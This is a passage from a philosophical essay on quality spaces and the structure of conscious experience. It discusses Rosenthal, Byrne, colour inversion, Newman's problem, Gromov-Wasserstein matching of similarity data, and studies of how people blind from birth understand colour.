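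Rosenthal also complains that Block says nothing informative about what qualities are. Block accepts that he can't define conscious quality without circularity. This is a disadvantage, but it doesn't make his view false. Rosenthal doesn't claim to have a proof. He thinks both sides have some support in common sense and that his theory does better overall, partly because it makes testable predictions. That is a fair reason to use the theory in research, where Block's view suggests few experiments, but a weaker reason to believe that there is nothing more to the look of red than its role in perception.

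Rosenthal also suggests why people put appearance first. Galileo held that the universe is written in the language of mathematics. Later thinkers decided that colours, as they look to us, had no place in such a universe, and moved them into the mind. Because they were still thinking of colours as they look, they concluded that the colours in the mind were nothing but looks. Rosenthal thinks this move was unnecessary, because people ordinarily think that tomatoes are red even when nobody is looking at them.

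### Keeping the tomato and dropping the quality

Byrne agrees that unseen tomatoes are red, and sees no need for any other kind of redness. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, he argues that there are no mental qualities of Rosenthal's kind. If there were, he says, the word "red" would have two meanings, one for tomatoes and one for experiences, and it doesn't.

Rosenthal had argued in earlier work that "red" has a special meaning when applied to experiences, because people talk about red experiences and call afterimages red although afterimages reflect no light. Byrne replies that "red experience" is philosophers' jargon and works like "red tape", in which "red" needs no special meaning. In Byrne's view, someone who describes an afterimage is talking about a patch that seems to be on the wall, not about her experience of it, and perhaps no such patch exists. People can also say that an afterimage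 is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" changed its meaning partway through that sentence, Byrne thinks it would sound as strange as "You and a low-carb diet are both healthy".

Byrne seems to be right about the word, but it is harder to see why mental qualities should need one. He argues that Rosenthal's higher-order theory requires people to be aware of their mental qualities whenever they consciously see anything, and that we would expect them to have a name for something so familiar. But Rosenthal now treats the higher-order theory as optional. He could say that scientists infer mental qualities from what people can tell apart, as biologists inferred genes from family resemblances, so we wouldn't expect ordinary speech to have a name for them.

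Marvan objects that it isn't clear why anyone should call Rosenthal's unconscious, role-defined entities "qualities", since they have so little in common with what people normally mean by the word. This objection becomes stronger if Rosenthal answers Byrne by moving further from introspection.

Byrne rejects part of Rosenthal's view but credits him with three insights: a perceptual state is conscious because its owner is conscious of something, what she is conscious of includes qualities, and those qualities can exist when nobody is conscious of them. Byrne thinks all three are plausible if the quality is the red of the tomato, which is still there when someone shuts the refrigerator door. The result is a first-order theory like one the philosopher Fred Dretske once held, on which seeing a barn is conscious because it makes a person aware of the barn, and she doesn't have to be aware of her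 own seeing.

This would simplify the experimenter's job. She could map the lights a man can tell apart and would not need to infer a matching map of his mental qualities. The trouble with counting those qualities would then matter much less.

But if perceiving something always makes a person conscious of it, nobody can perceive anything unconsciously. Byrne accepts this and, relying partly on Phillips, says the evidence for unconscious perception is unsettled. If Norman's participants did perceive the primes unconsciously, that is a serious problem for Byrne's theory. Byrne also leaves "being conscious of" a colour largely unexplained, and this notion is quite close to the notion of appearing that Rosenthal takes for granted.

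### Pain

Colour is a convenient example for Rosenthal because people use colours mostly to tell things apart. Pain also motivates people. A cook who touches a hot pan learns that it is hotter than the one beside it, but she also pulls her hand away and badly wants the feeling to stop.

Suppose an experimenter tests pain for just noticeable differences (JNDs), as Rosenthal suggests, by warming a patch of a woman's forearm in steps she can just detect. The steps form a line from lukewarm through hot to painfully hot. The line doesn't show where the warmth begins to hurt, because the step into pain is one JND long, like every other step.

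Suppose that a drug left the woman as good as ever at telling temperatures apart but stopped her from minding any of them. Her map would stay the same, but her experience would presumably be very different, because no temperature would feel unpleasant to her.

Rosenthal could have the experimenter ask the woman which of two stimuli is more unpleasant and find the smallest difference she notices. After taking the drug, she might say that neither was unpleasant, and the test would detect the change. But she would then be reporting how much she minded the stimuli, not just telling them apart. With an animal, the experimenter would have to find out which stimulus it worked harder to avoid, and would then be measuring what it wants as well as what it can distinguish.

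It would be better to include what a quality makes the perceiver do in its role. Research on smell suggests how this could work without introspection. Marvan, drawing on Young and colleagues, reports that people take smaller and less frequent sniffs of an unpleasant odour. The change begins within 150 milliseconds, whether or not they are conscious of the smell. An experimenter can measure sniffs as reliably as sorting, so Rosenthal could use them and keep his standard of objectivity. But he would have to give up the idea that a map built from JNDs alone contains everything there is to know about a quality.

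Pain doesn't straightforwardly support Block's view either. It's fairly easy to imagine the look of red helping someone find limes instead of tomatoes, but much harder to imagine someone in agony who has no wish at all for it to end. If that wish is part of what makes agony unpleasant, then agony's role does fix its unpleasantness, although the role isn't discrimination.

Rosenthal's way of describing appearances fits pain less well. According to Byrne, who thinks states of pain are perceptual, Rosenthal argued in 1986 that they aren't. If Rosenthal still holds that view, he can't describe a pain as how it seems when one perceives a certain kind of object, but he could compare it with the effect of a familiar stimulus, as people do when they call a pain burning or stabbing. Doctors usually understand patients who call a pain stabbing, even though most of those patients have never been stabbed,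 probably because the doctors have had sharp pains themselves.

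## Could two subjects share a structure and still have different experiences?

Suppose Clara and Ben sort paint chips alike, but Ben's colour experiences are Clara's rearranged. Philosophers call this inversion, and usually stipulate that nobody could notice it. Whether that stipulation makes sense depends partly on the geometry of colour experience. Any relation that holds between two of Clara's experiences must also hold between the two that replace them in Ben. Otherwise Clara and Ben will eventually disagree about which chips look alike.

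Mathematicians call a rearrangement that meets this condition an automorphism. It sends each point of a space to a point of the same space, one to one, and leaves every relation as it was. If *d*(*a*, *b*) is the distance between two points and *f* is the rearrangement, then

*d*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*)

for every pair. Leaving each point where it is always counts as an automorphism, known as the identity. A space is symmetrical if it has at least one other.

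Reversing a row of nine evenly spaced greys, from black to white, keeps the distance between any two the same. This is the row's only symmetry apart from leaving every grey in place. A man and his sister could therefore have reversed experiences of the greys and still agree about which are neighbours and how far apart any two are. But suppose that the steps between the greys look smaller to him towards the white end. The two darkest greys would then look very different to him and nearly the same to his sister. An experimenter could discover this by asking each of them whether the two darkest greys differ more than the two lightest. Kleiner (2024) points out in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* that an exchange of experiences that isn't a symmetry will show up in similarity judgements and in how people use colour words.

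### Which colours could change places?

In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might give one man the experience that a marigold gives another. Taken literally, this suggests reversing the rainbow, so that red changes places with violet, and orange with blue. In *Color, consciousness, and the isomorphism constraint*, Palmer (1999) asked whether anyone could detect such a change using what psychologists know about colour: which colours are similar, which look like mixtures of others, which look unmixed, how many dimensions they vary in, and how people divide them into categories. He concluded that the reversal would be detected.

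This is because some colours look like mixtures and others don't. Most people can pick out a red with no trace of yellow or blue, while violet looks both reddish and bluish. A woman with a reversed rainbow would experience violet when she looked at that red. She would have learned to call it "red" like everyone else, but if someone asked her whether it looked like a mixture of two other colours, she would say yes.

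Some exchanges are harder to exclude. Red, green, yellow and blue all have unmixed forms, so we can arrange the colours along three axes, from red to green, from yellow to blue and from black to white. Reversing any combination of these axes gives eight rearrangements, including the identity. Lightness eliminates half of them. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so yellow and blue can change places only if black and white do too. Three exchanges remain:

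- red with green;
- yellow with blue, together with black with white;
- all three pairs at once.

Palmer also thought that three exchanges of colours might go undetected, depending on whether certain colour categories matter. English speakers treat light red as a separate colour, pink, but they call light green "light green". If red and green were swapped for someone, a pale green leaf would look to her the way pink looks to other people. If people treat pink as a separate colour because of how it looks, she would find it odd that pale green had no name of its own. But she would notice nothing if they group colours this way only because they grew up with the word. An experimenter would have to know which explanation is right before using pink to detect an inversion.

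Kleiner doubts that colour space has the symmetries that inversion scenarios require. He calls CIELAB, a standard colour space, the closest approximation we have to a space of conscious colour experiences, and points out that it is highly irregular. If people also find some colours more pleasant than others, that would remove more symmetries. The argument from pleasantness seems stronger, because standard colour spaces distort the differences people see, and the irregularities in CIELAB may come from that distortion.

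Irregularities in colour space can make an inversion detectable in principle, but in practice the asymmetry must be large enough to stand out from ordinary differences between people. Rosenthal expects no two people to have exactly the same quality space, so some disagreement between Clara and Ben is normal. If swapping red and green would change a few distances by 2%, and ordinary people's distances differ by 5%, an experimenter would have no reason to suspect that Ben was inverted.

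### Does a symmetrical space fold?

Rosenthal thinks that undetectable inversion would be impossible even in a symmetrical space. He argues that if the relations on one side of an axis are the same as those on the other, the space represents the qualities on both sides as identical. One side would then be redundant, so the space would "in effect fold over on itself".

Folding the row of nine greys at the middle grey puts black on top of white, so coal and snow would produce the same mental quality. But the man tells coal from snow every time, so by Rosenthal's own premise black and white can't be the same quality.

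Folding removes even more distinctions from the ring of six stimuli described earlier. The ring has twelve automorphisms, made up of six rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and six reflections. A rotation can carry any point to any other, so all six points are structurally alike. If structurally alike points had the same quality, the ring would contain only one quality, yet the creature can tell all six stimuli apart.

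To see the mistake, we can list each stimulus's distance, in steps, from stimuli 1 to 6 in order. The list for stimulus 1 is 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and the list for stimulus 2 is 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2. No two of the six lists are the same. If we ignore which stimulus each distance refers to, all six contain the same distances. Rosenthal's argument treats points as one when their lists match in this way. But stimuli 1 and 2 are one step apart, and nothing is one step from itself, so they are different points.

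Some researchers who study the structure of experience appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from a branch of mathematics that describes things by their relations. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, summarise the idea as the claim that all of a quality's relations to other qualities, taken together, fully characterise it. This is true of the ring as long as the other points keep their names. The claim explains why 1 and 2 are different points, but not what makes the experience at point 1 the one it is.

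Rosenthal has a better reply available, which doesn't need folding. He ties each mental quality to a stimulus as well as to a place among other qualities. If the experimenter rotates the qualities by one place and leaves the stimuli where they are, the quality that went with the shortest wavelength now goes with the next wavelength. The rotation preserves the distances between qualities but changes their links to the stimuli. If those links are part of the structure, its only automorphism is the identity.

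Van Gulick (1999) defends a similar view in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, a commentary on Palmer. He argues that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside the colour space as well as inside it. For example, we associate red with the heat of fire and the alarming sight of blood, and these associations might contribute to what it is like to see red.

If stimuli determine which mental qualities people have, Clara's and Ben's colour experiences can't be inverted relative to each other. Both can tell blood apart from things of slightly different colours, so both have the mental quality of red when they look at it. Anyone who doubts that a quality's role in perception determines which quality it is will reply that Rosenthal has simply ruled out the difference by definition.

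His definition is harder to defend when the swap happens within one person. Suppose a surgeon rewires Rosa's visual system overnight, so that tomatoes affect her brain the way limes did the day before, and vice versa. She wakes up and complains that tomatoes look green, although she can still tell tomatoes from limes. If her mental quality depends on what her state lets her pick out today, tomatoes give her the quality of red, and she is wrong that they look green. If it depends on what states of that kind used to pick out, tomatoes give her the quality of green, and her present abilities don't determine which quality she experiences.

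Rosenthal could choose the second answer, that a state's normal role fixes its quality. But after twenty years with the new wiring, picking out tomatoes will presumably be the normal role of a state that once picked out limes. Either its quality changed from green to red at some point, perhaps without Rosa noticing, or a role it no longer has still fixes its quality. Rosenthal can accept the first alternative, because he allows that things can seem different to someone from how her mental qualities would suggest. He then has to explain Rosa's experience of tomatoes in terms of how they seem to her, which is what his opponents wanted to compare between people.

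Palmer sees the most hope for progress in biological changes within a single person, since Rosa can compare how tomatoes look today with how they looked yesterday. Nobody can compare how tomatoes look to Clara with how they look to Ben. He thinks objective knowledge of another person's experience appears impossible.

### Other qualities in the same places

So far, Ben has had only qualities that Clara also has. Suppose instead that whenever other people would experience colours, Felix experiences qualities that nobody else has ever had. They vary in three ways, form a circle like the hues, and have exactly the same distances between them as Clara's colours.

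The match between Clara's qualities and Felix's is an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves every relation. It isn't an automorphism, because it leads from one space to another, so this case doesn't need a symmetry. Felix's space also has all the irregularities that would expose a reversed rainbow, so they can't reveal that his qualities differ from Clara's.

Palmer's "isomorphism constraint" holds that behaviour can reveal whether two people's experiences have the same structure, but not any differences between experiences that share one. He illustrated such differences with an imaginary "color machine", whose states have the same structure as human colour experience.

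Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, replies that the case is not logically possible because nobody can coherently specify two different sets of sensory experiences with the same relations. The case is certainly hard to specify. If someone asks how Felix's experiences differ from Clara's, we can only repeat that they do, because every comparison we could describe would be the same for both.

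The same relations can hold among qualities that are plainly different. Loudness and brightness, for example, both run from faint to intense. If a woman can tell apart fifty evenly spaced levels of each, the two sets of levels have the same structure, but she would never mistake a loud note for a bright light.

Harrison could answer that the example leaves out most of the structure. Lights have hues, shapes and places in the visual field, while notes have pitch and timbre. A loud noise also makes people jump in a way that a bright lamp doesn't. If we include these relations, the two structures no longer match. This is a good answer, but it means a structuralist can't claim that a map of loudness alone would settle what loudness is like. Only the structure of a person's whole experience, including how it affects what she wants and does, might settle that, and nobody has mapped anything so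 large.

Viger (1999) objects that a system with human colour structure would have to be far more complex than Palmer's colour machine. The brain actively produces experiences through processes that scientists can study, and Viger thinks this rules out a passive observer inside who might witness differences that the structure doesn't capture. His objection is strong against the idea that Clara and Felix could have different experiences with nothing in their brains to account for it, but weaker if their brains do differ. Scientists might discover that two kinds of cell can support the same colour structure, and that Clara has one kind and Felix the other. They would still need to find out whether this difference between the cells affects what Clara and Felix experience.

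### Newman's problem

A structural description that fits both Clara and Felix leaves out the qualities of their experiences. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman argued that purely structural descriptions leave out much more. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, where Russell held that we know only the structure of the external world.

We can number six smells (coffee, soap, mint, leather, smoke and wet grass) from 1 to 6 in any order, and call two of them "neighbours" if their numbers are next to each other or if they are 1 and 6. The smells then form a ring with the same structure as the ring of six stimuli, and we can build it without knowing anything about how they smell.

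Any collection with the right number of members can be given any structure, because a binary relation in mathematics is just a set of ordered pairs, and we can choose whichever pairs we like. So if we know only that *some* relation arranges a creature's experiences in a ring of six, we know only that it has six experiences.

In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that researchers who attribute a structure to experience usually require only that its points be features of experience and that the relation between them exist. The second condition is then empty, for the reason Newman gave.

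With people, a researcher can avoid the problem by pointing. She can show a participant an orange chip and a red one and say that she means the similarity he sees between them, but she can't do this with a bat. Kleiner thinks Newman's problem is therefore most serious for theories that are supposed to apply to any system. His main example is integrated information theory (IIT), which calculates a mathematical structure from the causal organisation of a system and identifies that structure with the system's experience. He argues that, under the usual understanding of structural claims, we would learn from the result only how many features the experience has.

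Most answers to Newman restrict which relations count. Kob follows Russell in separating relevant similarities of structure from accidental ones. A researcher who compares colour experience with brain activity is comparing two particular relations, how similar the colours seem and how similar the patterns of activity are, so she isn't free to make up pairs. She still has to choose among many ways of measuring the similarity of brain patterns. Kleiner describes two other proposals. Lyre thinks the sense organs carry some relations of space and time over into the brain, which lets us refer to those relations directly. David Chalmers requires the relations to be natural rather than arbitrary lists, and concludes that the description needs something besides logic.

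These answers seem right to me about experiments, because experimenters who map colours have never been interested in arbitrary pairs.

They are a bigger problem for anyone who hoped to describe experience using only numbers and relations. "Orange is more similar to red than to green" is informative only to someone who already knows what it is for two colours to seem similar.

Kleiner looks for a condition that names no particular relation. He reuses a requirement from his work with Ludwig, that something in the experience must change exactly when the relation is disturbed. The "neighbour" relation among the six smells fails this test, because shuffling the numbers would change which smells are neighbours, but nothing about the smells would seem different.

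He also worries that his own answer identifies a structure only by its automorphisms. Suppose three colours lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another, and a rival description gives the distances as 3, 4 and 6. Rearranging the colours in any way changes the distances in both descriptions, so the identity is the only automorphism of either, and the test can't show which description is correct.

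This is especially awkward for structuralists. Kleiner defines structuralism about a set of experiences as the claim that each experience has a unique place in the structure, which is true exactly when the identity is the only automorphism. Structuralists therefore need spaces without symmetries, where this answer to Newman helps least.

### Is structure all there is, or all that anyone can know?

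The claim that science can describe only the structure of experience can mean two things. It may mean that experience has other features which science can't reach. Felix's case would then be possible, although nobody could ever establish that it was real. Or it may mean that experience has no other features, so once Clara and Felix have the same structure, there is no further difference to discover. Kleiner calls these positions epistemic and ontic phenomenal structural realism. Researchers can use quality spaces without holding either. Kleiner points out that most mathematical spaces in the sciences have symmetries and so don't give every point a unique place.

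The ontic view is the more controversial. Negro (2025) opposes it in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*, and William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup, whom Kleiner discusses, think Newman's problem counts against it. They argue that if we learn almost nothing about the world by describing only relations, consciousness must have intrinsic qualities, which don't consist in relations to anything else. Kob's answer to the problem also gives structural claims some content, but it requires only that people can recognise similarity.

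*Structural qualia* (2014) defends the ontic view. It first claims that everything the natural sciences study is structural. Anything that stands in a relation scientists study can itself be analysed into further relations, and if there are smallest elements, scientists can detect them only through their causal relations to other things. It then claims that consciousness is also fully structural, so science can study it.

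The first claim doesn't establish the second. A detector responds only to what affects it, so scientists would find nothing but relations whether or not the things related had intrinsic qualities. That is a reason to accept that scientific knowledge is limited to relations. To show that consciousness falls within that limit, a structuralist has to explain how something as apparently simple as the look of red could consist of relations.

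IIT offers one explanation. Hendren and colleagues describe its central conjecture as "all quality is structure". They use "structure" to mean how the parts of a single experience fit together, not how different experiences compare. The experience of a page, for example, includes the words, their extension across the paper and the time it takes to read them. The researchers admit that introspection can hardly break the redness of red into parts, but they hope that comparing colours will provide clues to its inner structure.

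This gives structuralists a new reply to Felix's case. They can agree that Clara and Felix have the same colour map but different experiences, and say that the difference lies in how each experience is composed. The map misses this difference because describing things purely by their relations to others leaves out their internal details, as *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper proposes a mathematical framework that combines relational and internal structure.

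The reply defends ontic structuralism but abandons the idea that a quality space determines what its qualities are like. It also leaves researchers without an independent way to check the hidden structure of red. IIT derives that structure from the brain's organisation, so only someone who already accepts the theory has reason to trust the result.

### Matching two maps without labels

A researcher who takes no side in this dispute may still want to know whether Clara's colour map matches Ben's. The researcher could compare the distance between red and green on the two maps, and do the same for every other pair of colours. This would assume that Clara's red corresponds to Ben's red, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

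Gromov–Wasserstein alignment drops the assumption. It starts from two tables of distances, *D* for Clara and *D′* for Ben, and looks for the best way to match the items in one with the items in the other. A third table, Γ, records the match. Its entry Γ*ᵢₖ* is the share of weight that links Clara's item *i* with Ben's item *k*. If each person has *n* items, every row and every column of Γ adds up to 1/*n*. A computer then looks for the Γ that makes

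Σ |*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ|² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all values of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. A term is large when the match links two colours that are far apart for Clara with two that are close together for Ben.

Suppose each of them has compared the same three chips:

| Pair of chips | Clara's distance | Ben's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 |

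If the computer matches each chip with itself, the squared differences are 4, 1 and 1. The sum counts each pair twice, with a weight of ⅓ × ⅓ each time, so the total is 12/9, or about 1.33. This comparison by labels shows only that the two tables disagree. But if the computer matches Clara's chip 1 with Ben's chip 2, her 2 with his 3, and her 3 with his 1, all the distances agree and the total is zero. Ben's experiences of the chips would then have the same structure as Clara's, but with the chips in different places.

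Three chips allow only six one-to-one matches, which a person could check by hand, but twenty chips allow more than two quintillion. The computer therefore starts from a rough match and improves it in small steps. It can get stuck on a match that no small step improves, even though a better one exists, so researchers run it from many starting points.

The tables can come from similarity ratings, such as those Kawakita and colleagues (2025) collected for colours. Hendren and colleagues cite this work and think such structures provide objective insights that introspection alone can't. They also stress that a match between relations is only a necessary condition for two experiences to be the same, not direct evidence that they are.

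A failed match can therefore be more informative than a successful one. If the ratings are reliable and no arrangement brings Clara's distances close to Ben's, their colour experiences differ in structure. If the best match pairs her red with his red and her green with his green, this is evidence against any exchange of colours that would have changed the distances. The evidence is stronger when the next best match is much worse. If exchanging red with green raises the total mismatch only slightly, a little noise in the ratings could reverse the result.

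For two creatures with the ring of six stimuli, the computer would find twelve matches with a total of zero and no reason to prefer one over the others. Adding the wavelengths would single one out, but only if we already assume that the same stimulus produces the same quality in both creatures. For Clara and Felix, the best match would pair red with red and green with green, and the total would be zero.

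## Can someone who lacks a sense understand the structure of its experiences?

Clara's and Felix's colour maps match exactly, although Felix experiences colour qualities that nobody else has ever had. A woman blind from birth has never had Clara's colour experiences or Felix's, but Andrew Lee thinks she can still understand how their experiences are arranged, which is part of what it is like to be either of them. If he is right, people can carry out at least part of Nagel's plan to describe experiences to those who could never have them.

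### What a listener needs

Lee treats a point of view as a set of capacities for having experiences. Most humans can see red, feel pain and smell cinnamon, but none can feel a seventh tentacle moving in a spiral. For him, a fact is objective in Nagel's sense if understanding it doesn't require the capacity for any particular kind of experience. Algebra is objective in this sense even though most animals will never understand it, because they lack the intelligence rather than a kind of experience.

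Understanding a fact is also different from knowing that it is true. Perhaps nobody could ever find out whether the universe contains a prime number of electrons, but anyone who knows what primes and electrons are understands the question. Lee likewise claims that people could understand facts about how a bat's experiences are arranged, whether or not they could discover them.

To understand a fact about how red looks, a person needs a concept of that look. Lee finds four ways to get such concepts. A person can introspect, as when they attend to their own toothache. They can abstract from many experiences of red things to the look those things share. They can extrapolate from the blues they have seen to a shade they have missed, which is David Hume's example. They can also recombine existing concepts, to think of seeing red while hearing a trumpet even if they have never done both at once.

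All of these start from experiences he has had or could have. However good he was at them, they wouldn't help him with an experience that varied along dimensions he had never experienced and shared no parts with his own. Lee thinks the most exotic experiences of bats or octopuses may be like this for humans.

Purely structural facts about experiences are easier to understand because they can be stated without naming any particular quality. For example, one experience might be part of another, or twice as great along some dimension. To understand such a fact, a person needs only structural concepts, such as number, part and magnitude, and the general concept of an experience.

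Lee argues that every subject of experience has the capacities to acquire structural concepts and the concept of an experience. Nobody can understand mathematics and physics, the standard examples of objective knowledge, without structural concepts. Any creature that has experiences has something to abstract the concept of an experience from.

Understanding a structure doesn't seem to require having had experiences with that structure. Mathematicians understand spaces with a trillion dimensions, and human experience probably contains nothing of the kind. Lee also rejects the idea that experiences have their own special kind of structure. People can sensibly ask whether time and our experience of time are both continuous, which they couldn't do if "continuous" meant something different in each case.

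Lee may need to add similarity between experiences to his list of concepts, though. He counts it as a purely structural fact that a certain metric models the similarities between some experiences. The metric is mathematical, but similarity between experiences may not be. If we leave similarity out and say only that *some* relation fits the metric, we run into Newman's problem and learn little more than how many experiences there are. So the listener also needs to know what it is for two experiences to be alike. A blind woman can learn this from aches, voices or smells, but a creature that had only ever heard one unchanging hum could not. It might not even be able to separate the idea of an experience from the idea of the hum. This is awkward for Lee, who wants structural facts to be understandable from every possible point of view, but it hardly matters for humans trying to understand what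 bats experience.

### Three dimensions or seven

Lee imagines an alien species with two kinds of experience, f-experiences and g-experiences. The f-experiences have the same structure as human colour experiences, which he describes as forming a bounded, asymmetrical, three-dimensional space. The g-experiences form an unbounded, symmetrical, seven-dimensional space.

We would learn from this that f-experiences vary in three independent ways and have limits, as colours do at the most vivid red. The g-experiences have no such limits and, unlike the f-experiences, could be inverted without changing any of the relations between them. We would need seven numbers to specify a g-experience, compared with three for a colour. If we marked ten steps along each dimension, we would have a thousand f-experiences to distinguish, but ten million g-experiences.

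We wouldn't learn whether the f-experiences look like colours, or whether they belong to a sense at all like sight.

Some philosophers may doubt that knowing the structure of experiences means knowing anything about what they are *like*. Lee answers that structural facts have the usual marks of facts about experience: people can discover them by introspection, and a complete account of what an experience is like would settle them. He adds that much of our knowledge in physics concerns structure, yet it would be absurd to conclude that physicists know hardly any physical facts.

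His point about introspection is more convincing than the comparison with physics. Nobody notices if physics leaves out what an electron is in itself, but Clara notices at once if a description of her experience leaves out how red looks to her.

Another objection is that structural facts are incomplete. Lee agrees, but replies that a list of qualities is incomplete too, since it leaves out how the qualities fit together. Someone who knows every colour in a painting still doesn't know the painting until she knows where the colours go. That is fair, but it doesn't help a blind woman who asked how red looks, because structural facts leave out the quality she asked about.

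The remaining worry is that structural facts are too uninformative to matter. Lee points out that they can be very specific, so everyone could understand more about alien experience than vague facts, such as that the aliens have experiences. The description "seven dimensions, unbounded and symmetrical" rules out nearly every other arrangement, and is no harder to understand for someone without the sense.

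How much that matters depends on what we want to know. Lee gives the example, without claiming it is true, that pleasure has the same structure as pain. If it were true, someone could have a complete structural description of an alien's feelings and still not know whether to help it or leave it alone.

In practice we would rarely have to rely on structure alone. Lee thinks this would happen only with creatures so exotic that we couldn't conceive of any of their experiences. With other creatures, we could combine structural facts with qualities we know from our own experience.

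### The gap between brain and structure

Philosophers say there is an explanatory gap between physical facts and facts about experience. Someone could know everything about a creature's body, brain and behaviour and still wonder what it is like to be that creature. Philosophers nearly always illustrate the gap with a quality, such as the look of red or the feeling of pain. Lee argues that there is also a gap for the structure of experience.

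Lee argues that the physical facts don't entail the structural facts about a creature's experiences, partly because a structural fact implies that certain things are experiences, and the physical facts don't entail that a creature has any. But he thinks the gap would remain even if we knew which creatures were conscious. He imagines one that we know to be conscious, and about which we know every physical fact but nothing more about its experience. On one hypothesis, its experiences vary in a single dimension and have no parts. On another, they vary in ten dimensions and have many parts. Neither hypothesis is about the qualities of the experiences. Lee says that what we know is compatible with both, even if one is more plausible.

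This affects any attempt to use discrimination to infer how experiences are arranged, because what a creature can tell apart is one of the facts we already had. Suppose the creature sorts pebbles by ten independent features. It might experience all ten, or its nervous system might use all ten unconsciously and produce only one feeling, an urge to pick the pebble up that varies in strength. A map of its just noticeable differences (JNDs) would have ten dimensions either way.

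Rosenthal would reply that the order of the stimuli carries over to the appearances. Lee would call this a bridging principle, a general claim that connects physical facts with facts about experience. Rosenthal may be right, but his principle doesn't follow from the discrimination data, so it needs support of its own.

Some support comes from colour-blind people. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked participants to rank pairs of colours by similarity. When people with normal vision ranked the colours themselves, multidimensional scaling produced the hue circle. When colour-blind people did the same, the circle collapsed along the red-green dimension, where they have trouble telling colours apart. Rosenthal's principle would predict this match between similarity judgements and discrimination.

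This makes the principle reasonable for humans. Applying it to a creature with a very different brain is riskier, and no single measurement could make it safe. Lee expects researchers to need behaviour, function, bridging principles and first-person evidence together. He suspects that the methods for finding structure won't differ much from those for finding qualities.

His own argument implies one big difference, though, which is that we can state rival hypotheses about structure but not about alien qualities. A researcher can say what it would be for a creature's experiences to have one dimension or ten, and look for evidence that favours one number. If she wonders which of two alien qualities the creature has, she can't say what the two are.

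### What blind people know about colour

Shepard and Cooper also had people rank the colours from their names alone. Colour-blind participants then produced the full circle, including the dimension that had collapsed when they looked at the colours. They had presumably learned from other people that certain colours differ, even though they couldn't see the difference.

People blind from birth have to learn everything about colour this way, so they provide the nearest human test of Lee's claim. In Shepard and Cooper's experiment, the rankings of all the totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. But the rankings came close to the normal colour circle for one participant with a rare condition, whose only working receptors were rods, which can't distinguish colours.

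Marmor (1978) got a better result with more people in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*. She knew of early findings by Shepard and Cooper, in which the answers of six blind adults formed just two clusters, warm colours and cool ones. She tested 16 students who had been totally blind since birth or early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15 on average, and 16 who could see. Each student ranked 36 cards, one for every pair of nine colour names, by how similar the two colours were. The blind students' cards were in braille. Marmor told everyone to count two colours as similar if they blended into each other, as white and grey do.

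All three groups produced a hue circle. The early-blind group made only two mistakes in the order, swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the students in that group agreed with one another much less:

| Group | Variation in the answers that the group's map accounts for | Students for whom it accounts for over half |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 16 of 16 |
| Late blind | 72% | 15 of 16 |
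| Early blind | 44% | 7 of 16 |

Marmor describes the early-blind students' knowledge as almost as precise as that of the sighted. This is generous, because the group's map accounted for only 8% of the variation for one of them. Some of the misfit may have had little to do with colour, since students with higher verbal intelligence fitted their group's map better in all three groups, and ranking 36 cards is fiddly.

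Lee claims only that someone without a sense *could* understand its structure, so the best student matters more to his argument than the average one. The map accounted for 83% of the variation in one early-blind student's answers, compared with 87% for the best-fitting sighted student. The students who did poorly don't refute Lee's claim, and they may never have had a reason to learn the structure.

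The early-blind students said they had learned what they knew mostly from conversations about rubies and sunsets or about how to dress for sighted people. Five reported thinking of the rainbow or something similar during the task, but the circle they produced as a group was no better than that of the ten who hadn't.

Later results conflict as well. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind “See” Colour*, found that people blind from birth produced an approximate hue circle, as did people who had lost their sight later. Shin, Ohmi and Lee (2015), in *The Space of Color terms in the Congenitally Blind*, found that the answers of fifteen people blind from birth formed dark, light, warm and cool groups, with no ordering by hue. Shin and colleagues used 16 Japanese colour names, including the names for black, white, grey and brown, which have no place on a hue circle. That might explain the dark and light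 groups, but not why the other colours were not ordered by hue.

Other studies cover more than similarity. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that Judy Kim and her colleagues compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people and found that the blind participants had a rich understanding of colour. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, they understood, for example, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. But *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, yet didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

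Much of this knowledge is available in ordinary language. *Learning about color from language* reports that statistical patterns in English word use predicted which adjectives people associate with colours, such as "hot" with red. The predictions worked for blind people as well as sighted ones, and worked best when the patterns came from fiction.

These experiments test knowledge of colour words, and a map of words need not match anyone's experiences. Sayim and Jameson's *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color* (2005) showed that the two match only loosely. People named the same reddish tile twice within about three minutes, surrounded by different tiles each time, and only 21% gave it the same name both times. Words can also change how people judge colours they are looking at. In Saysani's thesis, severely colour-blind people ranked coloured cards, and their rankings lacked a red-green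 dimension, as Shepard and Cooper would expect. The dimension appeared when the colours' names were printed on the cards.

When a blind woman says that red is closer to orange than to blue, she can be thinking about what it is like to see those colors, though she might be thinking only about paint or about the words. She has experiences herself, she knows from hearing and touch that some are more alike than others, and she knows that sighted people have some that she lacks. Once she puts these facts together, she knows something about what seeing is like for other people.

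### Why the hue circle isn't enough for Mary

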